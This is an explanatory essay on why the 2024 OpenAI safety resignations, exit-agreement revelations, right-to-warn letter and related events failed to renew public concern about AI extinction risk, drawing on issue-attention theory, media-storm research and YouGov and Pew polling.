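# Why the 2024 OpenAI safety departures and the right-to-warn letter did not revive public concern about AI risk

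## The 2023 wave, the events of 2024, and how attention to an issue rises and falls

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI will cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Philosophers and computer scientists had argued about it for decades before it began to appear regularly on front pages and in legislative hearings and opinion polls in the spring of 2023. Warnings returned in 2024, this time largely from people who had worked at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Two leaders of its safety research resigned in May, and current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter in June. By October, an AI safety bill had failed in California, and one of the field's founders had won a Nobel Prize and repeated his fears to the press. Newspapers covered all of these events, but the attention did not last as it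 had in 2023.

An attention spike is a rise in news coverage or searches, followed by a return to the earlier level within days or a few weeks. A sustained wave lasts for months because new events, actors and decisions keep drawing attention to the issue.

### Spring 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the first stories about it dealt mostly with cheating at school and copyright. The tone changed in February 2023. Microsoft and Google launched rival chatbots back to back, and the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose published a long, disturbing conversation in which Microsoft's chatbot professed love for him and urged him to leave his wife. In her Techdirt article *2023: The Year of AI Panic*, the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a hostile critic of the extinction warnings, treats that column as the turning point.

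Four events then came within eleven weeks. On 14 March OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model than the one behind the original ChatGPT. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, then published an open letter dated 22 March. Its signatories, soon more than a thousand, called on AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In early May Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies most current AI, left Google and said he wanted to speak freely about the dangers. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a single-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, then the three leading companies in the field.

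Each step gave reporters something new: a product readers could try, then a demand with a specific number, then an eminent defector, and then the companies' own chiefs agreeing that their product might kill everyone. Smaller events came in between. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had written about the danger for some twenty years, called in *Time* for a complete shutdown of advanced AI development. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee in May that the government should license the most capable models.

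Government events then gave reporters who had covered the pause letter in March a reason to return to the subject in the autumn. The Senate began a series of AI Insight Forums in September, President Biden issued an executive order on AI at the end of October, and the United Kingdom hosted an AI Safety Summit at the start of November. The dispute over the warnings also kept producing stories about extinction. Throughout the summer, critics such as Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, argued that talk of extinction distracted people from harms that AI was already causing.

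Weiss-Blatt instead attributes the wave to competition between news outlets for the most outlandish claim, and to about half a billion dollars that donors in the effective altruism movement, chiefly the foundation Open Philanthropy, had put into work on existential risk. Competition is a plausible cause, and researchers who study news coverage describe something similar. The funding explains less. By Techdirt's own count it began in 2014, and no comparable wave occurred for nine years, so it does not explain why this one came in the spring of 2023. The funding probably meant that organisations had letters, spokespeople and policy proposals ready once a chatbot began to worry the public.

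### Five events in 2024

- **14–15 May:** Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI, where they led the Superalignment team, a group that the company had formed in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI much smarter than people.
- **17 May:** The journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI's exit agreement tied departing employees' vested equity to a lifelong promise not to disparage the company.
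- **4 June:** Thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published the right-to-warn letter, in which they asked for protection when raising risks.
- **29 September:** Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill on safety duties for developers of the largest AI models.
- **8 October:** The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences awarded the Nobel Prize in Physics to John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton, and Hinton used the day's interviews to repeat his warning.

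### The issue-attention cycle

Political scientists have asked for half a century why some problems hold the public's attention while others lose it. Much of that work goes back to *Up and down with ecology* (1972), in which the economist Anthony Downs argued that American attention to a domestic problem follows a cycle that depends little on how bad the problem is.

The cycle has five stages. In the first, a bad condition alarms some experts, but the public takes little notice. In the second, a dramatic series of events suddenly alarms the public, who are also confident that somebody can fix the problem fairly soon. In the third, people learn what they would have to give up to solve the problem, and that part of it comes from arrangements that benefit many of them. In the fourth, interest declines as some people grow discouraged, others feel threatened and suppress the thought, and others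 get bored. By then, a different issue is usually entering its own stage of alarm, with the advantage of novelty. In the fifth, which Downs called a "twilight realm", interest returns only in brief bursts.

Downs did not think every problem goes through this cycle. Those that do generally have three traits: a minority suffers far more than the majority, the arrangements that cause the suffering benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and the problem is not, or is no longer, exciting in itself. AI fits the second trait well, since companies, investors and ordinary users all gain from the systems. It fits the first only loosely, because extinction has not happened and so has no victims. Downs's own example of the third was the urban riots of the 1960s, which held attention while television showed them every night and lost it when the riots, or at least the intensive reporting, ended. Extinction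 is a dramatic idea, but in 2024 television had no images of it to show.

In Downs's scheme, a problem in the twilight stage can regain attention for a while on its own, or some aspect of it can become linked to another problem that is now prominent. Downs also held that such a problem gets more attention on average than it did before its discovery, partly because the institutions and programmes created during the alarm survive it. Someone who applied his scheme literally in January 2024 would have predicted a year of short spikes above this higher baseline rather than a second wave.

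The scheme is weak because its stages have no fixed length, so almost any curve that rises and falls can be fitted to it afterwards. Peters and Hogwood's *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) tested one part of it against records of government activity and found that organisational activity peaked either together with public concern or in the period just after. A bill before a legislature in 2024 may therefore have been a late product of the alarm of 2023, and is weak evidence by itself that public interest was growing again.

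### Focusing events

Downs wrote little about what the dramatic events have to be like. The political scientist Thomas Birkland took up that question in *After Disaster* (1997), a study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He defines a "focusing event" as sudden and fairly rare. It does harm, or reveals the possibility of greater harm to come, and the harm falls on a particular place or community. Policymakers and the public learn of it at practically the same moment, so officials and industry have little time to agree on what it means before the public knows about it.

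Even a disaster of this kind does not change policy on its own. Birkland found that much depends on whether organised groups use it as proof that existing policy has failed. After an oil spill, environmental organisations are ready with demands, but hurricanes have no comparable constituency, and the attention tends to go to relief and rebuilding. On this account, a spike in attention becomes a wave when people can see the harm and a group is prepared to use it.

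The spring of 2023 is hard to fit into this as a general rule. GPT-4 arrived suddenly and everybody learned of it at once, but nobody could name a place it had damaged. People's own experience of talking to a machine that answered may have drawn their attention as a disaster would, though it is hard to see how that experience could be new to them a second time.

### Media storms

The third idea has the advantage of numbers. The political scientists Amber Boydstun, Anne Hardy and Stefaan Walgrave introduced it in 2014, in *Two faces of media attention*, where they defined a media storm as a sudden surge in coverage of an item that produces high attention for a sustained period. Walgrave, Boydstun and colleagues (2017), in *The Nonlinear Effect of Information on Political Attention*, restate the three thresholds:

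- coverage rises by at least 150% on the week before, to two and a half times its earlier level;
- the item takes up at least 20% of the front page;
- this lasts for at least a week.

They concede that the cut-offs are "somewhat arbitrary", but the cut-offs are strict. The *New York Times* ran 31,034 front-page stories in the eleven years from 1996 to 2006, or about 54 a week, so a storm required roughly eleven front-page stories on one subject in seven days. Only 112 items met the cut-offs, among them the Columbine school shooting and Hurricane Katrina.

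Media storms partly feed themselves. *When it Rains, it Pours* (2023) describes one mechanism from earlier research, which is that once a subject is big, editors accept small items about it that they would have ignored a week earlier. Boydstun's *Making the News* (2013) adds that reporters sometimes rush to an alarm and sometimes patrol a beat, investigating it in depth. An alarm alone produces a brief surge of coverage, while a storm requires reporters to arrive quickly and then stay on the subject.

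Coverage that crosses the threshold into a storm tends to be followed by more attention from Congress. Walgrave and colleagues compared the front pages with 15,435 congressional hearings. Outside storms, when a topic's average share of the front page over three months was one percentage point higher, its share of hearings in the following month was about 0.26 points higher. During storms the increase was larger. The comparison can't show that the press caused the difference, because politicians also learn of real events through coverage, and hearings generate some coverage of their own. Still, the result suggests that a modest, steady flow of stories about AI risk would influence Congress less than the same number of stories concentrated in a storm.

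A storm can still end within a week or two, in which case it counts as a spike under the definitions used here. A wave needs something that restarts the coverage. The Clinton-Lewinsky scandal, for example, set off several separate storms, each around a new key moment. Coverage in the spring of 2023 followed a similar pattern, whether or not any one event would have passed the 20% test.

### Coverage, salience, concern and influence

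When people say the public stopped caring about a problem, they may mean a drop in coverage, salience, concern or influence. Coverage is how much the news media publish about the problem. Salience is how often people think of it, or name it as important, without prompting. Pollsters usually measure salience with an open-ended question, such as Gallup's about the most important problem facing the country. Concern is how worried people say they are when a pollster raises the subject. In April 2023, for example, 46% of Americans told the polling company YouGov that they were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. Influence is the effect on what institutions do, including their hearings, laws, budgets and company rules.

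These can move in opposite directions, and the best example is the one Downs offered as a test of his cycle. In 1965 Gallup gave Americans a list of ten national problems and asked which three the government should attend to. Air and water pollution was picked by 17%. In April 1970, just after the first Earth Day, 53% picked it. *Environment an enduring concern*, in Resources, reviewed the polls up to 1977 and found that pollution had largely disappeared from the problems people named unprompted. It also found that environmental stories had received little prominent coverage since 1972, apart from the occasional oil spill.

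By those two measures, attention to the environment had risen and fallen much as Downs described, but concern about pollution grew. The share of Americans who called air pollution a "very serious" problem rose from 34% in 1973 to 66% in the autumn of 1976, and the share for water pollution rose from 40% to 67%. Over the decade, Congress passed a series of strong environmental laws and the country spent billions on pollution control, so the movement had its most productive years while headlines declined. In 1977, 47% still thought the government was spending too little on the environment, against 11% who thought it was spending too much.

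Public concern and policy can also change independently. Walgrave and colleagues found that, after controlling for coverage, the share of people who named a topic as the country's most important problem had no statistically significant effect on the number of hearings about it the following month. So the 2024 warnings could have changed a law or a company's conduct without reviving public interest. They could also have left people more worried without officials noticing.

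### What a second wave would have needed

These theories and the events of 2023 suggest four conditions. The most basic is new information, because the first storm threshold measures change from one week to the next, and a warning that readers have already heard changes nothing. The pause letter and the extinction statement had already made the general case for worry in 2023, so the public had to learn something more from a resignation a year later, about either the systems or the company that built them.

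The 2023 wave of concern arose without visible harm. Either public concern does not require such harm, or the novelty of the chatbots took its place once and could not do so again. We cannot tell which from the events of 2024, because none of them involved an accident that people could watch. Comparing them with warnings that did follow a visible incident is more likely to answer the question.

An identifiable decision gives the public someone to pressure and reporters a date to plan coverage around. 2023 had a summit and an executive order. Of the five events of 2024, only SB 1047 gave a named official a yes-or-no choice to make by a deadline.

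The last condition is that people keep the story going after the first week with documents, testimony and new demands. In 2023, funded organisations and famous scientists did much of this. In May 2024, OpenAI's former employees had the most to tell, but the company had asked them to sign away their right to criticise it.

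## What polls, searches and news counts show

The evidence that the 2024 warnings did not make Americans more worried about extinction comes mostly from one poll question. Since spring 2023, YouGov has asked Americans at irregular intervals how concerned they are about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth. Our World in Data notes in *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* that pollsters have rarely repeated a question about AI for long enough to show a trend, so there is little to check YouGov's results against. Search and news data exist for every day of 2024 and could cover the periods between polls, but researchers have mostly used them to answer other questions.

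### The extinction question

YouGov first asked the question on 3 April 2023, twelve days after the date on the pause letter. The main readings up to the middle of 2025 were:

| Dates of the poll | Respondents | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 adults | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 adult citizens | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 adults | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 adult citizens | 36% |
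| 5–7 March 2025 | 1,132 adult citizens | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 adult citizens | 43% |

Seven weeks after Hinton's Nobel Prize, YouGov found concern seven points lower than in November 2023, which was about six months before the first resignations. Concern had barely changed by March 2025, but by the end of June it was back at its November 2023 level.

Some of the decline in concern came before the events of 2024. The share of respondents who were not very or not at all concerned grew from 40% in April 2023 to 47% that November. It was 49% in March 2025, so most of the increase came before the first resignation.

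The 2026 poll results are not all directly comparable with earlier ones. In one poll, YouGov asked about "a technology", rather than AI, ending the human race, and 41% were concerned. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that between 2023 and September 2026, after that summer's incidents, concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%.

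### How solid the seven-point fall is

If both polls had been simple random samples, the standard error of the difference between November 2023 and December 2024 would be

√(0.43 × 0.57 / 1,989 + 0.36 × 0.64 / 1,110) ≈ 0.018,

or 1.8 percentage points. The fall is nearly four times as large, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3.4 to 10.6 points. The luck of who happened to answer would very rarely produce a gap that big.

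However, YouGov draws its respondents from an opt-in panel of people who have signed up to take surveys, then weights their answers so that the group matches the country on age, race, education, past vote and other characteristics. Weighting makes some people's answers count more than others', so the result is noisier than that of a simple random sample of the same size. The published margin of error gives a rough idea of how much. A simple random sample of 1,110 people would have a margin of 2.9 points, and YouGov put the margin for December 2024 at about 4. If the November poll was noisier by the same factor, the standard error of the difference rises to about 2.5 points and the interval widens to between 2 and 12 points. That interval still excludes zero, but the fall may have been small.

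The margin of error also doesn't account for differences between people who join survey panels and people who don't. If panel members are always a bit more or less anxious than the country, most of that bias cancels when one YouGov poll is compared with another, unless the panel or the weights change in between. The December weights included how people had voted in the 2024 presidential election, which took place after the November 2023 poll.

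The format changed too. YouGov ran the November 2023 poll in a single day as one of its daily questions. The December 2024 figure came from a week-long survey with many other questions about AI, and it covered adult citizens rather than all adults. What people have just been thinking about can affect how worried they say they are.

A repeated YouGov poll suggests that question format matters less than one might fear. Critics complained that the first poll, in April 2023, had primed people by mentioning "profound risks to society and humanity" just before the extinction question. A few days later, YouGov ran it again without that prompt. This time it listed AI among nine possible causes of extinction, and people who thought AI could not possibly end the human race skipped the question about concern. The total was still 46%. Some of these changes may have raised the figure while others lowered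 it, and the same survey had a clear sign that context matters. Only 43% were concerned about the human race ending at all, which makes little sense if 46% were concerned about AI ending it.

In the December 2024 survey, only 28% of people with jobs were concerned about losing work or hours to AI, compared with 34% in YouGov's August 2024 survey and 35% in June 2025. YouGov later described the August and June figures as steady, without including the December one. The wording may have differed slightly, but if worry about jobs was also unusually low in December, some of the drop in worry about extinction may have come from the sample or the questionnaire. The main reason to think the drop was real is that YouGov got almost the same figure for extinction, 37%, from a fresh sample three months after the December survey.

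Even if the fall is real, it can't be attributed to any particular cause. The two readings are just over a year apart, and all five events and a presidential election took place between them. Concern could have risen after the right-to-warn letter in June and fallen back by November without showing up in this series. Shifts of that size do seem to happen. The figure rose six points in less than four months between March and June 2025.

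Polls taken just before and just after the letter might not have shown whether it changed public concern either. With two samples of about 1,100 people each and the same allowance for weighting, a change has to be larger than about 5.5 points to be distinguished from sampling error.

### Polls taken while the events were happening

There appear to be no published results from YouGov's extinction question between May and November 2024. The closest available measure is its question about workers' own jobs, asked in March and August, before and after the resignations, the revelations about OpenAI's exit agreements and the right-to-warn letter. Concern went from 35% to 34%. This is some evidence against a general surge of anxiety about AI that lasted through the summer, but much weaker evidence about concern over extinction, because someone can take a warning about losing control of AI seriously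 and still expect to keep their job.

### Why general worry stayed high

The Pew Research Center asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives Pew's latest figures. The share answering "more concerned than excited" was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022. It jumped to 52% in 2023 and has hardly moved since, at 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in June 2026.

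Pew's measure of general worry held steady while worry about extinction seems to have fallen. Both can be true because Pew asks about daily life, where the obvious dangers are to jobs, privacy and the ability to tell what is real. Someone who feared extinction in April 2023 but had stopped thinking about it by the next year could still dislike deepfakes and give Pew the same answer both times. Pew's question also doesn't measure how strongly people feel, so someone who was already more concerned than excited in 2023 could have become far more alarmed in 2024 without changing the total.

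Young people were the most worried age group on one question and the least worried on the other, which is good evidence that the two questions measure different things rather than one underlying fear of AI. In April 2023, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. In Pew's survey the same year, 42% of the youngest group and 61% of the oldest were more concerned than excited about AI.

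Age groups can also move in opposite directions while the total stays steady. Pew's figure for adults under 30 fell from 42% in 2023 to 39% in 2024, then rose to 47% in 2025 and 55% in 2026. Over the same years, the figure for people 65 and over fell from 61% to 59% and then 56%, before returning to 59%.

In YouGov's March 2025 survey, 58% of respondents were very concerned about misleading video and audio deepfakes, 53% about erosion of personal privacy and 48% about replacement of human jobs, but only 14% about the end of the human race. In December 2024, when concern about extinction was at its lowest in the series, 68% of Americans still wanted more regulation of AI. The public was therefore still worried about AI at the end of 2024, even if fewer people were worried about dying from it.

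General worry is also high outside online panels. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,397 randomly selected adults in March 2026, 80% said they were very or somewhat concerned about AI. The question is broader than Pew's, which asks people to weigh concern against excitement, so the two figures can't be directly compared.

### Concern without salience

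Few voters who think AI is likely to cause human extinction rank it as a top issue. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a survey of 3,008 registered American voters for the magazine The Argument, taken between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In the survey, 27% said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. Of all voters surveyed, 25% expected extinction without ranking AI as a top issue. That leaves about 2% who did both, or roughly one in fourteen of those who thought extinction likely.

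The numbers don't establish the title's claim that these voters "don't care." Respondents could choose only two issues, so someone who sincerely fears AI may still have put prices or health care first. People may also tell a pollster that extinction is likely without firmly believing it. In either case, they would be unlikely to call a legislator about it.

In 2023, too, few people thought first of AI's risk to human survival, at least in Britain. In the week of the AI Safety Summit, when newspapers were once again full of warnings about that risk, YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* reported that only 18% of Britons thought of it first when AI came up. Half thought first of everyday effects, such as those on jobs and society. The figures were much the same as when YouGov last asked.

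Americans were also more worried about other threats to humanity than about AI. In the second poll of April 2023, two-thirds were concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity and two-thirds about world war. Pandemics and climate change came next, and AI was fifth. Nuclear war was still well ahead in August 2025, when 55% of the people who answered YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) picked it as one of up to three likely causes of extinction. Many Americans already believed that AI was a real danger but ranked it behind more familiar ones, so the warnings of 2024 would have had to do more than persuade people of that.

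### Search interest

Google searches can show how much people look up a subject without a pollster prompting them. Searches about existential risk from AI rose steeply in the spring of 2023 and had fallen back towards their usual level by the end of the year. By then, interest in AI ethics, algorithmic bias and copyright was higher than before the spring, so people hadn't lost interest in AI as a whole. The drop came months before anyone resigned from the Superalignment team.

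This gives a starting point for 2024 but doesn't measure what happened during the year. There appears to be no published analysis of weekly searches around the five dates. Google Trends would complicate such an analysis because it reports searches as a share of the highest point in the selected period and place. A real spike in June 2024 may look negligible on a chart that includes spring 2023, while a small one can look large on a chart of 2024 alone. The choice of search term also matters, since someone who looked up OpenAI's exit agreements or SB 1047 may never have searched for "existential risk".

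### News counts

The best figures on the rise in coverage stop a year before the resignations. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) draws on 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, published in the six months before and after ChatGPT's release. Coverage of AI rose tenfold after the release, and its language turned more towards danger and risk. The data end on 31 May 2023, the day after the extinction statement, so they cover the rise but none of the decline.

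*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) covers English-language articles about AI published by outlets in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. The researchers used the language model GPT-4o to extract every negative effect of AI that the articles described, which produced 47,731 one-sentence summaries from 16,312 articles.

The share of this coverage that was about existential risk depends on the denominator:

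- Two of the researchers read 1,060 of the summaries and put 38 of them, or 3.6%, under existential risk. That is a share of the negative effects mentioned, and even this sample includes 97 summaries that they judged to contain no negative effect at all.
- GPT-4o then sorted all the summaries, and 7.2% of the 16,312 articles had at least one about existential risk. This share is higher partly because an article has about three summaries on average and needs only one to count.
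- The same articles make up less than 3% of the 42,853 articles about AI that the researchers had started from, many of which reported no harm of any kind.

The 7.2% figure is probably too high. When the researchers checked GPT-4o against their own reading, it found 95% of the summaries about existential risk, but a quarter of those it put in that category were wrong. If those error rates held for the whole collection, the true share of articles would be closer to 6%. The researchers' instructions to the model also defined existential threats as inequalities in access to AI, which looks like a copying mistake. The check suggests that GPT-4o mostly relied on the category's name rather than that definition.

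None of this changes the ranking much. Societal risks, including lost jobs and political deception, appeared in about half of the articles, and legal and rights-related risks in a third. Extinction was a minor theme in worldwide coverage of AI harms, even though it had made front pages in May 2023. But the researchers pooled almost three years of articles, so nobody can tell from their results whether extinction's share rose in May 2024 or had been falling since summer 2023.

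The news collections also have gaps. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) could retrieve the text of only 17.5% of the 178,172 articles they found for *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, a companion study of six countries. The rest had disappeared or were behind a paywall or sign-up page. Ryazanov and colleagues deliberately excluded subscription sites, including the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*. That is reasonable for a study of what most people read for free, but it works badly for studying resignations and leaks to the press, because subscription papers do much of the original reporting on them.

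The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news reports of harm from AI and of events that could have led to harm. Its working paper *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts these reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks and privacy, and tracks each theme's share of coverage over time. Some themes gained share, some lost it, and others rose and fell. A theme can lose share even as the number of stories about it grows, if other themes grow faster. The monitor is also poorly suited to tracking coverage of the events of 2024, because a resignation or an open letter may lead to many stories about AI risk without any AI system having malfunctioned.

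In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) studied millions of newspaper articles and Twitter posts from 2018 to 2024, along with interviews with 57 people who work in AI. They looked for frames, the accounts of what a story is about, and identified the dispute over whether to speed AI up or slow it down as one of the three main debates. They did not aim to count stories before and after particular events, and their last interviews were in 2023.

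Nobody seems to have published the most useful measurement, a weekly count of stories about AI risk around the five dates, from Google Trends, GDELT (the news database behind both Allaham studies) or Media Cloud (an open archive of online news). A researcher could use existing data to count the articles that mention OpenAI together with safety or extinction for each week of 2024, and check whether any week's count reached two and a half times the previous week's, the first of the media-storm thresholds. Testing the other two would mean going through newspaper front pages by hand. For now, researchers have to judge the length of each burst of coverage from the stories and their publication dates.

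## The May resignations and OpenAI's exit agreements

Much of what the public learned in 2024 about OpenAI's treatment of its safety researchers came out between 13 and 23 May. Two team leaders resigned, anonymous sources accused the company of breaking a promise about computing power, a reporter exposed a secret contract, and the actress Scarlett Johansson accused OpenAI of copying her voice. The stories came so close together that journalists often covered several in one article. Journalists could also connect them to events six months earlier, when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman and then took him back.

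### The board crisis of November 2023

A non-profit board controlled OpenAI's commercial business. Most directors had no financial stake in it, and their first duty was to develop AI safely rather than to make money for investors. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying in public only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Sutskever, who was a director as well as chief scientist, voted to dismiss Altman and told him the news.

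The staff rebelled, and Altman arranged to take most of them with him to Microsoft. Within five days he was chief executive again. Sutskever wrote that he regretted his part in the firing, and he and several other directors left the board. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites sources who said Sutskever never returned to work, although he formally remained an employee until May.

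The directors never explained themselves in detail, so outsiders could read the episode as a dispute about safety or as a fight over who ran the company. In *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, the law professor Peter Salib (2024) conceded that "pure corporate politics" had been a possible reading at the time. Either way, people were arguing about whether Altman told the truth, and they had not settled the question when OpenAI's safety researchers began to resign.

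### The resignations

On Monday 13 May 2024 OpenAI introduced GPT-4o, a model that could speak in a cheerful female voice. Altman posted one word about it, "her", the title of a 2013 film in which a man falls in love with an AI assistant voiced by Johansson. The next day, OpenAI (2024) announced that Sutskever was leaving and that Jakub Pachocki would replace him as chief scientist. In a friendly farewell, Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build "both safe and beneficial" artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a person. Soon afterwards Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team with him, posted just "I resigned."

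The team was ten months old. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) had explained that OpenAI's existing methods of making AI follow human intentions relied on human supervision, and that people could not reliably supervise AI much smarter than themselves. The new team was to build an automated researcher of roughly human ability, then give it a great deal of computing power to do the rest of the research. OpenAI set a deadline of four years. It also said that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, could lead to human extinction.

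For three days Leike gave no reason for leaving. On 15 May Fortune (2024) asked whether OpenAI's safety team was gradually emptying. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI: Exodus*, counted seven safety researchers who had left within six months, two of whom OpenAI had fired for allegedly leaking confidential information. Readers of *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*, a running log on the forum LessWrong, guessed, without offering evidence, that the company had timed its product launch to draw attention away from the resignations, or that the two men had timed their exit to benefit from the launch.

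Leike explained his resignation on X on Friday 17 May. He wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about the company's priorities, and that the disagreement had reached a breaking point. He thought OpenAI should spend much more effort on security, monitoring and preparing for its next models, and feared it was not on course to do so. He said his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune, CNBC, Euronews and Engadget all quoted his statement that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

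Leike's thread was mostly about his employer, OpenAI. He called building smarter-than-human machines inherently dangerous, but he didn't describe any accident, alarming test result or dangerous model.

That same Friday, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had dissolved the team. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) added the news to its account of Leike's reasons. The company moved the team's remaining members, about 25 people, to other groups. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike the next day. They thanked him, agreed that safety work had to match the stakes of each new model, and said they would put more weight on testing models under development than on theories about controlling future ones.

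The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, an outsider who had worked alongside the safety researchers, gave a milder account of the company. In *Openness on OpenAI*, he wrote that in two years there he had never come across people laughing at those who took safety seriously, though he admitted that he had dealt mostly with the safety-minded. His account doesn't contradict Leike's, because a company can respect its safety researchers and still give the chips to other teams.

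### The promised 20% of computing power

On 21 May Kahn reported in Fortune that the Superalignment team had never received the computing power OpenAI had promised it. About six people who knew how the team worked spoke to him anonymously because they feared losing their jobs, their equity or both. They said the team's share never came close to the promised 20% and that managers routinely turned down its requests for extra chips between quarterly budget rounds. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Kahn.

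Five of Kahn's sources said that the shortage grew worse after the board crisis, when Sutskever could no longer argue for the team inside the company, but one said that the team had been short from the start. If that source is right, the shortage began in July 2023 and can't have been a punishment for Sutskever's vote in November.

There is good evidence that the team lacked computing power. Leike said so under his own name, and TechCrunch had a similar account from someone on the team, who may have been one of Kahn's six. It is harder to establish whether OpenAI broke its promise, because the promise was vague. The company had pledged 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", over the next four years. According to one of Kahn's sources, nobody told the team whether this meant 20% each year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of it in the fourth. After ten months,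 the amount due could have been anything from a fifth of what OpenAI had in July 2023 to less than 2% of it. OpenAI had also pledged the computing power to the problem of controlling superintelligence, and the new team was its main bet but not the only group working on that problem.

The pledge was also smaller than it sounded. Mowshowitz quotes Zack Stein-Perlman's comment that the pledge was a share of a fixed amount, while the company's needs were growing exponentially. If OpenAI's total had doubled every year, the promised fifth would have fallen to 10% of the total after one year and a little over 1% after four.

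An unsigned online summary of a 2026 *New Yorker* investigation, *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, puts the team's actual share at between 1% and 2%, often on the oldest hardware. That agrees with what Kahn's sources told him, but an unsigned summary is weak support for an exact figure. On the evidence, OpenAI gave the team far less than most readers of the 2023 announcement would have expected, and it worded the announcement loosely enough that it could deny a breach.

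### How the exit agreement worked

Kelsey Piper's first report appeared on the same day as Leike's thread. In it, Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, explained why former employees had been so quiet. Her second report, which Vox published on 22 May, drew on hundreds of pages of leaked documents. Between them the two reports describe how the process worked:

1. OpenAI paid its staff partly in units, a form of equity that vested (became the employee's own) on a schedule. Many employees expected to get most of their pay this way, and their units could be worth millions of dollars.
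2. When someone left, the company sent a letter saying that they had to sign a release of legal claims within 60 days to keep the units that had already vested.
3. The agreement that came with the letter went far beyond legal claims. Anyone who signed it promised never to criticise OpenAI, for the rest of their life, and got nothing in return except the units they had already earned.
4. The agreement was itself secret, so a former employee who admitted that it existed was breaking it. Anyone who broke it could also lose their units.
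5. In two cases that Piper reviewed, the papers expired after seven days. One employee asked for another week to look at them, and a company representative answered that the agreement required a signature within seven days.
6. When one former employee refused to sign and hired a lawyer, OpenAI changed the threat. He could keep his units, but the company would exclude him from future tender offers, the occasional sales at which staff of a private company can turn their equity into cash.

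OpenAI claimed that the incorporation documents of the holding company that managed its equity gave it the authority to do this. The documents gave it "sole and absolute discretion" to cut to zero the vested holdings of anyone it dismissed, and to decide who could take part in a tender offer. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Piper that a threat to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". Most people who received the papers signed them.

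The secrecy made the ban on criticism much more effective, because reporters and people considering a job at OpenAI could not tell whether a former employee who said nothing was content or had signed an exit agreement. The arrangement became public after Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left in April 2024, refused to sign. Mowshowitz reports that the equity Kokotajlo expected to lose made up 85% of his family's net worth. Few people would give up that much for the right to criticise a former employer, so it is not surprising that the secret had lasted for years.

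### What the signatures show

Altman apologised on Saturday 18 May, a day after the first report. He wrote that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and never would, that the provision should not have been in any document, and that he "did not know this was happening". *OpenAI changes exit contracts so employees can leave without having equity revoked* (Davies, 2024) reported his promise to change the paperwork. In a message to staff leaked to Vox, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

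Four days later Piper published the names of the people who had signed the documents.

| Document | What it did | Signed by |
|---|---|---|
| Termination letter | Made vested units depend on signing a release within 60 days | Jason Kwon and Diane Yoon, vice president of people |
| Non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreement | Banned criticism for life and kept the agreement secret | Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer |
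| Incorporation documents of the holding company, 10 April 2023 | Gave the company power to cancel vested equity or block its sale | Sam Altman |

Altman signed the incorporation documents, which included the power to cancel vested equity, thirteen months before he said he hadn't known about that power. Chief executives sign many long documents written by lawyers, and his signature doesn't prove that he read those passages or knew how the company was using them on departing staff. Gizmodo went further than the evidence allows when it wrote that the leak suggested "Altman did know". Business Insider wrote more carefully that the new report questioned his claim.

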